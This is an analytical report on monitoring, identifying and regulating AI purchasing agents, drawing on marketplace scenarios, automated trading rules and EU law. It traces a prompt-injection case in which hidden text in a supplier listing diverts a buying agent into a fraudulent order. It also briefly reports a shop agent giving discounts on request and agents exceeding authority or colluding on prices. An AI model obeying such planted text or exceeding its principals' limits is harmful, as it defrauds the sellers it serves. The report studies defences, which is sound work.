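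Real-time monitoring does not require anyone to store an agent's actions, so it suits customers who refuse to have their data logged. But it can catch only problems that are detectable as they happen, such as a breach of a spending limit.

Activity logs let people investigate what an agent did. The logs may have to be kept after the agent is gone, because harm can surface after it has finished its work. Whoever holds a log can limit how many records outsiders see and in how much detail. For example, a marketplace investigating a hijacked purchase needs one complete record. A regulator looking into a parallel price rise could start with summary figures for many sellers.

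In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe systems that need not be part of the agent, comparing them to traffic lights rather than driving lessons. One is *identity binding*, which links an agent's actions to a legally responsible person or company. An intermediary could keep the name private and release it only under set conditions, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

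A *rollback* is a standard way to undo an agent's action. Unlike an identifier, which is useless on a site that can't read it, a rollback tool is useful even if few firms adopt it. But easy refunds could make vendors and sellers less careful, so the paper suggests charging users a premium or making them bear part of each loss.

### A signed web request, step by step

Any program can identify itself as ChatGPT in its user-agent string. Network addresses don't reliably identify an agent either, because cloud companies rent the same ones to many customers. A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth uses digital signatures instead. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the September draft.

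1. The vendor creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. Before the agent sends a request, its software signs a short text with the private key. At minimum, this text contains the marketplace's domain name, the vendor's web address, the times at which the signature starts and expires, and a code that identifies the key.
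3. The request carries the signature, a list of what it covers, and the vendor's address.
4. The marketplace fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests.
5. If the signature is valid, the marketplace can log, slow down or block this vendor's agents by name.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the vendor's private key signed the text. It does not show that the agent is honest, that the seller authorised the order, or that the web address belongs to a real company. In the hijacked purchase, the agent would sign the fraudulent order like any other.

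The minimum signature doesn't cover the order itself. Anyone who copied it could attach it to a different request to the same marketplace until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. To tie the signature to 400 cases from a particular supplier, the vendor would also have to sign a digital fingerprint of the order's contents. The draft makes this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, but a marketplace should require it for purchases.

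A stolen key is a more serious problem, because the draft has no way to cancel one. The vendor can remove the key from its website, but other sites may keep accepting it until their stored copies expire, which would take a day with the setting in the draft's example.

### Adoption by late 2026

Large companies began using these signatures before the standard was ready. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI's agent as verified and links to its published keys. Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* describes how the company, which carries and protects web traffic for other companies, checks signatures and lets each customer allow, delay or block verified agents. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, Vercel checks signatures too, and Amazon's cloud service for browser agents signs by default.

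The standard is late. The blog post *web-bot-auth* gives 30 April 2026 as the target for sending the specifications to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) for approval, but Lumar reports that the working group adopted its first draft only in September. The blog post also reports that Cloudflare recommends signatures that last about one minute, which leaves little time to reuse a stolen one.

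These accounts show which firms have the technology but don't give the share of agents' requests that carry a signature. Some developers still see little reason to sign. Perplexity declined to label its assistant, and Meta launched Muse without a published label. Amazon can still refuse an agent that signs its requests.

### Proving who authorised the agent

OAuth 2.0 is a common standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. A calendar app, for instance, receives a digital pass, called a token, that lets it read appointments. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends this system to agents with a credential that lets a site check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person has allowed this kind of action.

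The seller might tell the agent to buy phone cases until Friday and spend no more than $1,000 per order. Software would turn these instructions into precise rules, and the seller would issue a signed credential containing them. The agent would present the credential with each order. If the agent tried to order 4,000 cases for $8,000, the marketplace could refuse, even if the vendor's own cap had failed.

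Sharing information about an agent's limits can prevent other mistakes. South and colleagues give the example of an agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary password. The portal gives it a patient's records, including a video that the agent can't process, and the doctor relies on a diagnosis that ignores the video. If the portal had received information about the agent's limits, it could have prompted a person to watch the video.

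*AI Identity* (2026) reports that in current practice, agents often reuse the person's own token or hold a permanent key with far too much access. When an agent reuses the token, the site can't tell it from the person. The survey also finds no production-ready standard for longer delegation chains. If the seller's agent passes a task to a second agent, which passes it to a third, the marketplace can't verify that the last one acts for the seller.

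Several proposals would fill this gap. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) would add delegation chains to OpenID Connect, a widely used sign-in standard. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains that standard, cites separate IETF drafts on agents that act for users and on carrying an identity from one service to the next. A marketplace can't check every rival format, so vendors need the standards bodies to settle on one.

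### Signed purchase authorisations

Payment companies are applying the same idea to purchases. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses signed records called "mandates". An intent mandate states what the buyer wants and within what limits, so the agent can buy while the buyer is away. A cart mandate records that the buyer approved particular goods at a particular price. Visa and Mastercard have announced their own schemes for payments by agents.

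If the seller's intent mandate allowed any supplier up to $1,000, it would permit an $880 order from the fraudster. With a cart mandate, the seller would see the unfamiliar supplier before payment, but approving every cart would bring back the approval fatigue that Anthropic measured. The seller could use an intent mandate for known suppliers and a cart mandate for a first order from a new one.

After a fraud, the bank could still use the mandate to see whether the seller had approved this basket or only set general limits, but somebody would have to decide who bears the loss.

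### Tracing the hijacked purchase

Suppose the seller has given a broad permission, and the vendor's system splits the work between two agents.

| Time | Event | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The seller signs a permission to buy phone cases from any supplier, up to $1,000 per order | Seller and vendor |
| 9:01 | The vendor's orchestration layer tells a buying agent to order 400 cases from the cheapest supplier | Vendor |
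| 9:02 | The buying agent chooses Supplier A, at $2 a case | Vendor and laboratory |
| 9:03 | The agent opens Supplier B's listing, which contains hidden instructions | Marketplace, vendor and laboratory |
| 9:04 | The agent chooses Supplier B, at $2.20 a case | Vendor and laboratory |
| 9:05 | The agent orders 400 cases from Supplier B for $880 | Marketplace and vendor |

Every signature is valid and the order is within the seller's limit, so a marketplace that checked only the delegation chain would find nothing wrong. But the chain narrows the search, because it shows that the seller's permission and the vendor's task were both sound at 9:01. The order doesn't match the task, so something changed between then and the order.

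The vendor's log of what the agent read at 9:03 shows the change. The marketplace should also keep the listing as it stood then, since the fraudster may edit it within the hour. To check that the two texts match, the vendor could send the marketplace a *hash*, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. The vendor would not have to reveal anything else the agent read. Both companies would need to extract the text from the page in the same way, or the codes would differ even for an honest listing.

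None of this works well unless the companies can tell which records belong together. The vendor could give each task a random number and include it in the signed order, and every party could store the number with its own records. A common log format would need only a few more fields:

- the time and the account
- the action
- the hash of the text that the agent read just before the action
- the name of whoever approved it

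A new number for each task would also keep marketplaces from using it to follow a seller from site to site.

### Finding and contacting the other firm

An agent that carries no label is harder to trace, but Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace one without registering every agent in advance. An investigator places a distinctive phrase, called a canary, in text that the agent will read. The company that serves the model then searches its logs for the phrase. In their tests, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them. A second kind is built to survive paraphrasing, and an operator who strips it out makes the agent worse at its task.

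A canary works only while the agent is still reading. After a purchase is complete, the order number could serve the same purpose, because the model receives the confirmation and the laboratory logs it.

The marketplace then needs someone to contact. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a public card on which an operator can list its name, contact address, purpose and expected rate of requests. Anyone could host a registry, which is a list of links to these cards. If OpenAI's agents had used such a card in July, Hugging Face could have looked up whom to contact.

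However, the contact address is optional, and the operator doesn't have to answer. An address alone is also not enough, since the Medicare warning sat in a public mailbox for almost 36 hours. A contact point for stopping agents needs staff at all hours who can pause a single task. A request to pause a task should give the task or order number, the time and the reason. The sender should sign it so that a competitor can't pose as the marketplace and have a rival's agent shut down.

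Wider incident reporting would help firms that never dealt with a faulty agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes collecting reports from the people and agents that deal with one. Companies may hesitate to report their own failures, so the paper points to aviation, where confidential reports help the whole industry learn. It also warns that AI could flood such a system with convincing false reports.

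An exchange between firms could start small. A marketplace that removed a malicious listing could send the listing's hidden text to the major laboratories and vendors without naming any buyer. The recipients would then search their logs and warn affected customers.

### China's plan for an agent registry

China has gone furthest towards a single national system. In May 2026 it published a framework that includes plans for a national registration platform, which would give agents digital IDs so the authorities could trace them. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that high-risk sectors such as healthcare will also face mandatory standards, government filings and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves.

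Seven national standards followed in June. They cover how agents identify themselves, find one another, collaborate and use outside tools (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). The market regulator wants a unified identity system for all agents, according to Anews' *China designing identity management system for AI agents* (2026). The standards also cover suspending and revoking an agent's identity, which Web Bot Auth does not. But they are recommendations, not law, according to Darth Sahara's *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией и контролем доступа* (2026).

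China's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for standards on agent identity but does not yet set out how an agent would prove its identity or its authority to act for someone, as Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* points out. The registry would also have to grow quickly. TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) puts the number of active agents at 4.95 million in 2026 and reports that it could be about 40 times as high, at 197 million, by 2030.

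The size of an agent registry depends on what counts as an agent. Meta's Muse had more than 10 million users by October, and each has a separate copy. With a single entry for Muse, a marketplace would know to call Meta, which is enough to get help. Registering every copy separately would let the authorities follow each user's agent from site to site.

### Privacy, secrecy and power

As agents take over people's shopping and correspondence, records of what the agents did reveal more about their owners' lives. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that governments or companies could abuse these records for surveillance. Identity binding through an intermediary reduces the danger, but the intermediary's files become a target for thieves. Even customers who pay for privacy may leave a trace. The paper cites a "no-logging" service from Google that kept logs for 72 hours.

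Proof of delegated authority can also expose business secrets. If the marketplace can read in the seller's credential that the agent may pay up to $2.50 a case, it learns the most the seller will pay. It might pass that on to suppliers or use it in its own shop. The seller's bank could instead check the price against the limit and send the marketplace a signed yes or no.

Verifying an agent's identity also doesn't show that its user is honest. Cloudflare notes that end users can control ChatGPT's agent, so the agent's signature confirms only that OpenAI runs it. Certificates of good behaviour can also be unreliable. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than others.

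Small developers can easily meet the technical demands of Web Bot Auth, since they need only a web address and a pair of keys. But marketplaces may still admit only developers they recognise. Anyone can read a private key included in open-source software, so each user of an open-source agent would need their own. However, Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person makes that person easy to track. A non-profit could issue free, short-lived keys to these users, much as Let's Encrypt does with website security certificates.

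Whoever issues or checks identities gains power over who may trade. Cloudflare routes more than 16% of the world's internet traffic and began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). Its employees helped write the signature and registry drafts. Websites can change Cloudflare's settings, but many will keep the default. A national registry would concentrate this power further, because a government could cut an agent off from every site at once.

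These objections are strongest against a system that identifies every agent everywhere, and much weaker if agents must identify themselves only when they place an order, make a payment or publish a post. The marketplace already knows which account is buying by then, so learning the vendor's name reduces the seller's privacy only slightly. People and researchers could still send agents to read public pages anonymously. Several competing registries should be able to issue identities, and a vendor should be able to move between them without losing its history.

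Identifying agents would also help with the parallel price rise. If pricing agents signed their price changes, the marketplace could see whether rival sellers used the same vendor's product, which it can't learn from the prices alone.

### Who should keep, share and pay for each record

The firm that creates a record can usually keep it most cheaply and should share only what a particular case requires. The table applies this to the marketplace example.

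| Record | Kept and paid for by | Shared with |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's permission and limits | Vendor, with a copy for the seller | The marketplace, as a yes or no; an investigator, in full |
| What the agent read before each order, and what it did | Vendor | The seller; the marketplace, for its own listings only |
| The text sent to and from the model | Laboratory, or whoever serves the model | The vendor; others through the vendor or a regulator |
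| Listings as shown, orders, signatures and prices | Marketplace | The buyer and its vendor, for their own orders; a regulator, for price histories |
| The legal identity behind a vendor's key | Registry, from vendors' fees | The marketplace, after a justified complaint |

Storage would cost very little. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 customers who each place 100 orders a week, and it keeps 50 kilobytes of text per order. After a year it holds about 2.6 terabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, this costs $52 a month, or about half a cent per customer, which the vendor can include in the subscription. Protecting the data and answering requests will cost far more, which is a reason to delete routine records after a few months unless the law requires keeping them longer.

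When the marketplace reports a suspicious order, the vendor and the laboratory should preserve the matching records the same day, even if they dispute the report. Looking up one numbered order takes minutes, so they should do it free of charge. A firm that wants a search across thousands of customers should have to pay for it and show a regulator or a court why it needs the search.

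## How do financial markets divide these duties for automated trading?

Automated trading is the most developed working example of dividing the control of software among several parties. Financial markets had to control trading programs long before AI agents existed. A faulty program can lose millions of dollars in minutes and distort prices for everyone else. Regulators have therefore divided the work of testing, monitoring and stopping these programs among the trading firm, its broker and the exchange.

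EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, interprets the term broadly in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). If a program chooses the price, the rules apply, and having a trader approve every order doesn't exempt the firm from the other controls.

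### The path of one order

Suppose an investment firm's program is meant to buy 10,000 shares at $20 each, but a fault makes it order a million shares, worth $20 million. The firm isn't a member of the exchange, so it trades through a broker that is. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out the duties of the firm and the broker, and its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) covers the exchange. The caps in this example are assumed.

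1. **Before launch.** The firm tests the program away from the live market and checks that it communicates correctly with the broker's system. A designated person approves it, and the firm limits the number, price and value of its orders.
2. **At the trading firm.** Software checks the order's price, value and size before it leaves, and counts the messages the program sends. A cap of 50,000 shares would block the faulty order.
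3. **At the broker.** The order passes through a second set of checks, which only the broker can change. If the first cap failed, a $5 million limit on this client would block the order here.
4. **At the exchange.** The exchange checks the price, value and size again and rejects an order that breaches its limits. It also limits how many orders each member can send per second.
5. **During and after trading.** The firm and the broker monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. They also compare their own records with the exchange's.

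The overlap is deliberate, because each company knows something different. The firm knows what its program was supposed to buy, the broker knows how much the firm can afford to lose, and the exchange knows what trading is normal for that share. ESMA says that firms should not rely solely on the exchange's checks.

The broker's checks must be "separate and distinct" from the client's, though the broker may use tools from another company or from the exchange. The law requires separate control of the limits, but one bug could still defeat both sets of checks if the client and the broker bought the same product.

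### The American market access rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010. It applies to brokers with access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers, trade with their own money or let customers send orders under the broker's identity. A broker must block orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit, as well as orders that look wrong because of their price, size or repetition. It must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

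The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. Under one exception in the SEC staff's guidance, according to the National Law Review, a broker may hand specific regulatory checks to a client that is also a broker, but only if the client is better placed to make them and isn't trading for its own account. A broker may also use another company's risk software if it keeps exclusive control and examines the software itself.

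Brokers have exclusive control over their customers' limits, so a customer can't raise its own. The SEC calls brokers gatekeepers, and they suit the role because every order passes through them and they know who their customers are.

### Europe's duties for all three parties

The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, gives the trading firm more direct duties. Its Article 17, *Algorithmic trading*, requires the firm to test and monitor its systems, set limits and prevent erroneous orders. A broker that gives clients electronic access must also make sure those clients follow the rules. ESMA says the broker alone is responsible for a client's compliance if the client isn't a regulated investment firm.

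The firm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately and to identify the program and the trader or client behind each order. The broker assigns every client a code and must be able to stop that client's orders. If a client passes its access on to its own customers, the broker must be able to tell their orders apart but doesn't need to know their names. Similarly, a marketplace could suspend one seller's agent through the vendor without learning who the seller is.

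European firms must also ensure that regulators, exchanges and brokers can always reach the staff who monitor trading. The firms must test these contact arrangements, including those for use outside trading hours.

The exchange's duties come from Article 48 of MiFID II and the technical standard for trading venues. The exchange must vet members before admitting them and reassess them every year. Members must use the exchange's test facilities and certify that they have tested their programs for the risk of causing market disorder. The exchange doesn't have to check that the testing for disorder was adequate, so it can admit a member with a poorly tested program.

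An exchange can suspend a member and cancel that member's unfilled orders. Cancelling a completed trade is more serious, because another investor may already have relied on it. The standard requires exchanges to be able to cancel trades when their own systems malfunction, and to publish their cancellation policies.

### The software vendor

The vendor has few direct duties under these rules. ESMA says a trading firm that buys a program remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with them. The firm must therefore get what it needs from the vendor by contract, including access to data and test records. It must also be able to suspend trading without the vendor's consent.

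This avoids a dispute over whether the vendor or the user should have acted. But it assumes that the user has staff who can understand the program and enough bargaining power to obtain the records. European trading firms must employ people with technical knowledge of their algorithms, while the seller of phone cases has no such staff.

ESMA accepts that a firm may lack direct control over a system it has bought. In that case, the vendor can promise by contract that the system complies, but the firm remains responsible to the regulator. An AI laboratory that sold its model to the vendor rather than to the trading firm would have an even less direct relationship with the regulator.

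### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed American shares, led to a loss of more than $460 million. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how it happened.

Knight's order router split each customer's order, called a parent order, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

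In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, orders using that setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without a working counter, it kept sending child orders for customer orders that were already complete. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

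Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to the router, and the monitoring screen didn't display the limit or send an alert.

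Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. Other investors were also affected, as the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. According to SEC (2013), the case was the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss gave Knight a far stronger reason to be careful than the penalty did.

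The rule and the prospect of such a loss had not been enough to prevent the failure. The rule had applied to Knight for a year, and the company's review had concluded that its controls complied. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after using test data in live trading, but it fixed only that fault without considering whether other systems could send bad orders.

### Which layer could have stopped it?

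The SEC's order identifies several checks that Knight lacked. The estimates of what exchanges and customers could have done are inferences from its account.

| Layer | Possible check | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Knight's software team | A second technician checks all eight servers | Finds the fault before trading begins |
| Knight's operations staff | Someone reads and acts on the emails | Allows up to 89 minutes to fix the fault |
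| Knight's router | Software compares outgoing orders with customers' orders | Stops the excess orders almost at once |
| Knight's capital controls | Orders stop when the firm's total position reaches a limit | Limits the loss |
| Exchanges | They slow Knight's orders or halt a stock after a sharp price move | Reduces the harm after it has begun |
| Knight's customers | None | None, because their orders were correct |

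A firm-wide limit could have stopped Knight's router within a minute. The firm's unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of $148 million a minute. At that rate, they would have reached a $100 million limit after about 40 seconds.

The exchanges were less able than Knight to recognise the fault. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would probably not have caught it. The orders also went to several trading centres, none of which had Knight's record of what its customers wanted.

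Knight had controls at earlier stages, but the fault arose after orders had passed them. A buying agent likewise needs a check at the last step, where the harness submits the order, and that check should count the total bought for each task.

To prevent such loops, ESMA now expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order. The EU's technical standard also requires a trading program to shut down after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person restarts it. The same rule would suit a buying agent that runs overnight, because an unexpected series of orders would shut it down until the seller woke up.

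### Trading halts

A trading halt can limit damage before anyone has found the cause. Throughout trading hours, European exchanges must run automatic mechanisms that can halt or constrain trading. They must publish their policies but can keep the exact trigger points secret, which makes it harder for traders to exploit them. In April 2025, ESMA's *Final Report on SI notification, volume cap and circuit breakers* proposed a revised standard with new rules on these mechanisms.

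In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally pauses trading in all shares for 15 minutes. Separate limits apply to sharp moves in individual shares.

Halts also stop people who have good reasons to trade, such as an investor who needs cash, and the fear of being unable to sell may prompt others to sell before a halt begins. An online marketplace could use a narrower halt that pauses automated price changes for one product but keeps it on sale at the last normal price.

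### The dispute over Regulation AT

American regulators disagreed about whether to regulate trading firms' code as well as brokers and exchanges. In 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). The rule would have required some trading firms to register, test their programs and apply their own pre-trade limits, alongside controls at brokers and exchanges.

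The most disputed part of the proposal would have let the CFTC and the Justice Department inspect a firm's source code without a subpoena. Supporters thought investigators might need the code to understand a disruption. Trading firms replied that the code contained their most valuable secrets and that a government copy could leak. In 2016, the CFTC narrowed the proposal to cover fewer firms and required the commissioners to approve access to code, but the changes didn't settle the dispute.

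The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in 2020 and adopted three general principles for exchanges instead. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading. It must put all electronic orders through its own pre-trade controls and report significant disruptions to the CFTC.

General principles are easier to adapt when technology changes, and they let trading firms keep their code private. But they leave exchanges to decide how strict to be with firms that pay them trading fees. A marketplace that earns commission from its sellers' agents would have a similar conflict of interest.

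Knight's failure is stronger evidence for limiting orders than for routinely inspecting code. An inspector who saw only the new program could have missed the old function on the eighth server, whereas a functioning capital limit would have worked even if nobody had found the bug. Inspecting an AI agent's code would show its spending caps but reveal much less about how the underlying model would respond to a strange listing. Investigators would learn more from the order log and the model's inputs.

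### What regulators have said about AI agents

Financial regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. ESMA's non-binding briefing of February 2026 covers AI in trading generally, rather than agents specifically. ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. Retraining a model may count as a change that requires new tests, and ESMA warns that many small adjustments can together amount to such a change. When a vendor regularly updates a seller's agent, each update may look too minor to test, even if the updates together require it.

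FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, addressed agents more directly in its annual oversight report of December 2025. It warned that agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and that their many steps could be hard to trace. It suggested that brokers consider monitoring agents' access to systems, recording their actions and deciding where a person must approve them. These suggestions created no new duties for the companies that build the agents.

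The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it did not plan new rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. In January 2026, it opened a review of AI's long-term effects on retail financial services, including the use of agents that act for consumers. People who use such agents may have no professional knowledge and no compliance staff, a problem that the trading rules largely avoid.

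### What would work on an open marketplace?

Exchanges have licensed members, standard orders and known identities, and most websites have none of these. A share order specifies a product, price and quantity in a fixed format, whereas a listing for phone cases may also contain photographs, a description and a returns policy, any of which could mislead an agent.

| Feature of financial markets | Would it transfer? | Reason |
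|---|---|---|
| Spending and quantity limits outside the agent's control | Yes | They work without understanding why the agent made a mistake |
| A code for each client and a way to stop one client | Yes, for agents that identify themselves | The vendor can link each order to a seller's account |
| Emergency contacts | Yes, for large vendors and platforms | Small ones may need a shared service |
| Testing before access | Partly | Small marketplaces can't test every agent |
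| Price limits | Partly | They suit common products better than unique ones |
| Trading halts | Partly | A marketplace can pause price changes without closing |
| Cancelling orders | Partly | The supplier may already have shipped the goods |
| Licensing every participant | No | It would exclude many small sellers and consumers |
| Making the user solely responsible | No, for small users | They can't inspect the agent or negotiate the contract |

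An online purchase also has no broker. The vendor handles every order, as a broker does, but may have little money and no licence. A bank or card company is usually licensed and knows its customer, but it normally sees the amount paid rather than the goods bought. A signed payment authorisation could give the bank more to check.

The vendor and the bank could divide the broker's work. The vendor would check the quantity and supplier, and the bank would enforce a spending limit that neither the agent nor the vendor could change. The marketplace would not need to know which agent placed the order.

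This arrangement would handle the ordering error well, because pre-trade limits are designed to catch similar mistakes. It would help less with the hijacked purchase, because the fraudulent order had an ordinary size and price.

Pre-trade limits would do almost nothing about the parallel price rise. They block prices that are far from the current market price, but when rival agents raise prices together, the market price rises too, so each new price stays close to it. A seller's agent that cut its price sharply would be more likely to trigger the limit than one that joined the rise.

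## What does the law require of each party, and who pays for harm?

Regulations require firms to test, record or supervise an AI agent before anything goes wrong, and liability law determines who pays afterwards. Legislators wrote most of these laws before agents were common, so a dispute over an AI agent that makes purchases can depend on rules meant for safety equipment, web hosting or stolen bank cards.

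### When the EU AI Act covers an agent

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, sets the most detailed monitoring duties. It divides them among the provider of a general-purpose AI model (the laboratory in the phone-case example), the provider of an AI system (the vendor) and the deployer (the seller). The marketplace has no duties under the Act for an agent that belongs to someone else.

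*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that an agent will usually count as an AI system under the European Commission's guidance. But most of the Act's duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. An agent is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, for example as a safety component, or if its intended use falls within one of eight areas. These include recruitment, education, credit scoring and the administration of justice. Buying stock and setting prices are not on the list, so most of the Act does not apply to the vendor or the seller.

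A general-purpose agent is harder to classify. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer is not enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, if the provider's website showed the agent sorting job applications, a line in the terms forbidding its use in hiring would not exclude that use. Even experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI in an appliedAI Initiative study cited by Gardhouse and colleagues.

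The high-risk duties have not started. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the EU adopted in June 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A major reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late.

### The duties, article by article

- **Article 12:** the provider must build a high-risk system so that it records events automatically throughout its life.
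- **Article 14:** the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it.
- **Article 25:** a firm that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then help with documents, known faults and access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out such a use.
- **Article 26:** the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it sees a serious risk, it must suspend the system and report the problem.
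- **Article 55:** a laboratory whose model poses "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models, must test the model, reduce those risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.
- **Article 72:** the provider of a high-risk system must keep collecting and analysing data on how it performs after sale. Where relevant, this includes how it interacts with other AI systems.
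- **Article 73:** the provider must report a serious incident to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, whether or not the agent built on the model is high-risk. A laboratory can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta has refused. The code requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also names collusion between AI systems as a possible source of risk, but collusion that added a few pence to the price of phone cases would be unlikely to count as a systemic risk. The code lists methods for identifying agents only as optional safeguards.

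One rule that does apply to ordinary commercial agents is Article 50. Since August 2026, it has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. An agent that haggles with a human supplier by email must therefore disclose that it is an AI, but an agent that only fills in order forms probably doesn't have to.

Complying with the Act is weak evidence that an agent can run a shop well. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that ran a small office shop for Anthropic, sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts when employees asked. A later version lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's offices and gave away a games console. Running a shop is not a high-risk use, so the Act would have required very little. Even for a high-risk agent, Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and consistency, which are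 much easier to measure when a system sorts images than when it sets prices.

### Must deployers actually oversee the agent?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act requires providers to design for oversight but barely obliges deployers to carry it out. A provider must either build oversight into the system or tell the deployer what to set up. Under Article 26, as they read it, the deployer must only appoint competent people, watch the system and suspend it when a risk appears. The deployer does not have to put the provider's oversight measures in place, even though it is closest to what the system does.

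Article 26 is stricter than this suggests. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to take technical and organisational steps to ensure that they follow those instructions. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for implementing the measures "indicated by the provider", which implies that they must implement them. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, the same maximum as for a provider.

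However, the deployer's duty is only as precise as the instructions. If they require a manager to approve every purchase above $1,000, a deployer that lets the agent buy freely is in breach. But an authority has little to enforce if the only instruction is to "supervise appropriately". A vendor may prefer vague instructions because strict ones put customers off, or it may list dozens of precautions that nobody will follow so that it can blame the customer later. Regulators should therefore examine the instructions as closely as the software.

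The criticism of Article 14 is more convincing. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the article assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and stop or reverse its actions. A stop button could not have undone the ordering error. The vendor also needs detailed information about the model to build good oversight, and the Act doesn't require the laboratory to provide enough.

### What the Digital Services Act asks of platforms

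The marketplace's main EU duties come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to most platforms since February 2024. The DSA has no special rules for AI agents. It mostly concerns what users post, so it fits the hijacked purchase well, because that attack begins with a listing.

Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor what users post. The marketplace can choose to scan every listing for hidden instructions, but Article 8 would be an obstacle for an EU country that wanted to make this compulsory. Under Article 6, a platform is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out.

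The first report of a malicious listing is therefore important. Suppose the vendor finds the hidden text and reports it to the marketplace with the page's address. Article 16 requires the marketplace to have a way of receiving such reports and to decide on them promptly. A report that makes the fraud obvious also gives the marketplace knowledge of it, so if ten more agents buy from the listing the following week, the marketplace can no longer claim that it did not know.

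Article 30 requires marketplaces to collect traders' names, addresses and payment details and to try to verify them. This should deter some fraudsters. But the rule covers traders who sell to consumers, so a supplier that sells only to other businesses, as in the phone-case example, probably falls outside it.

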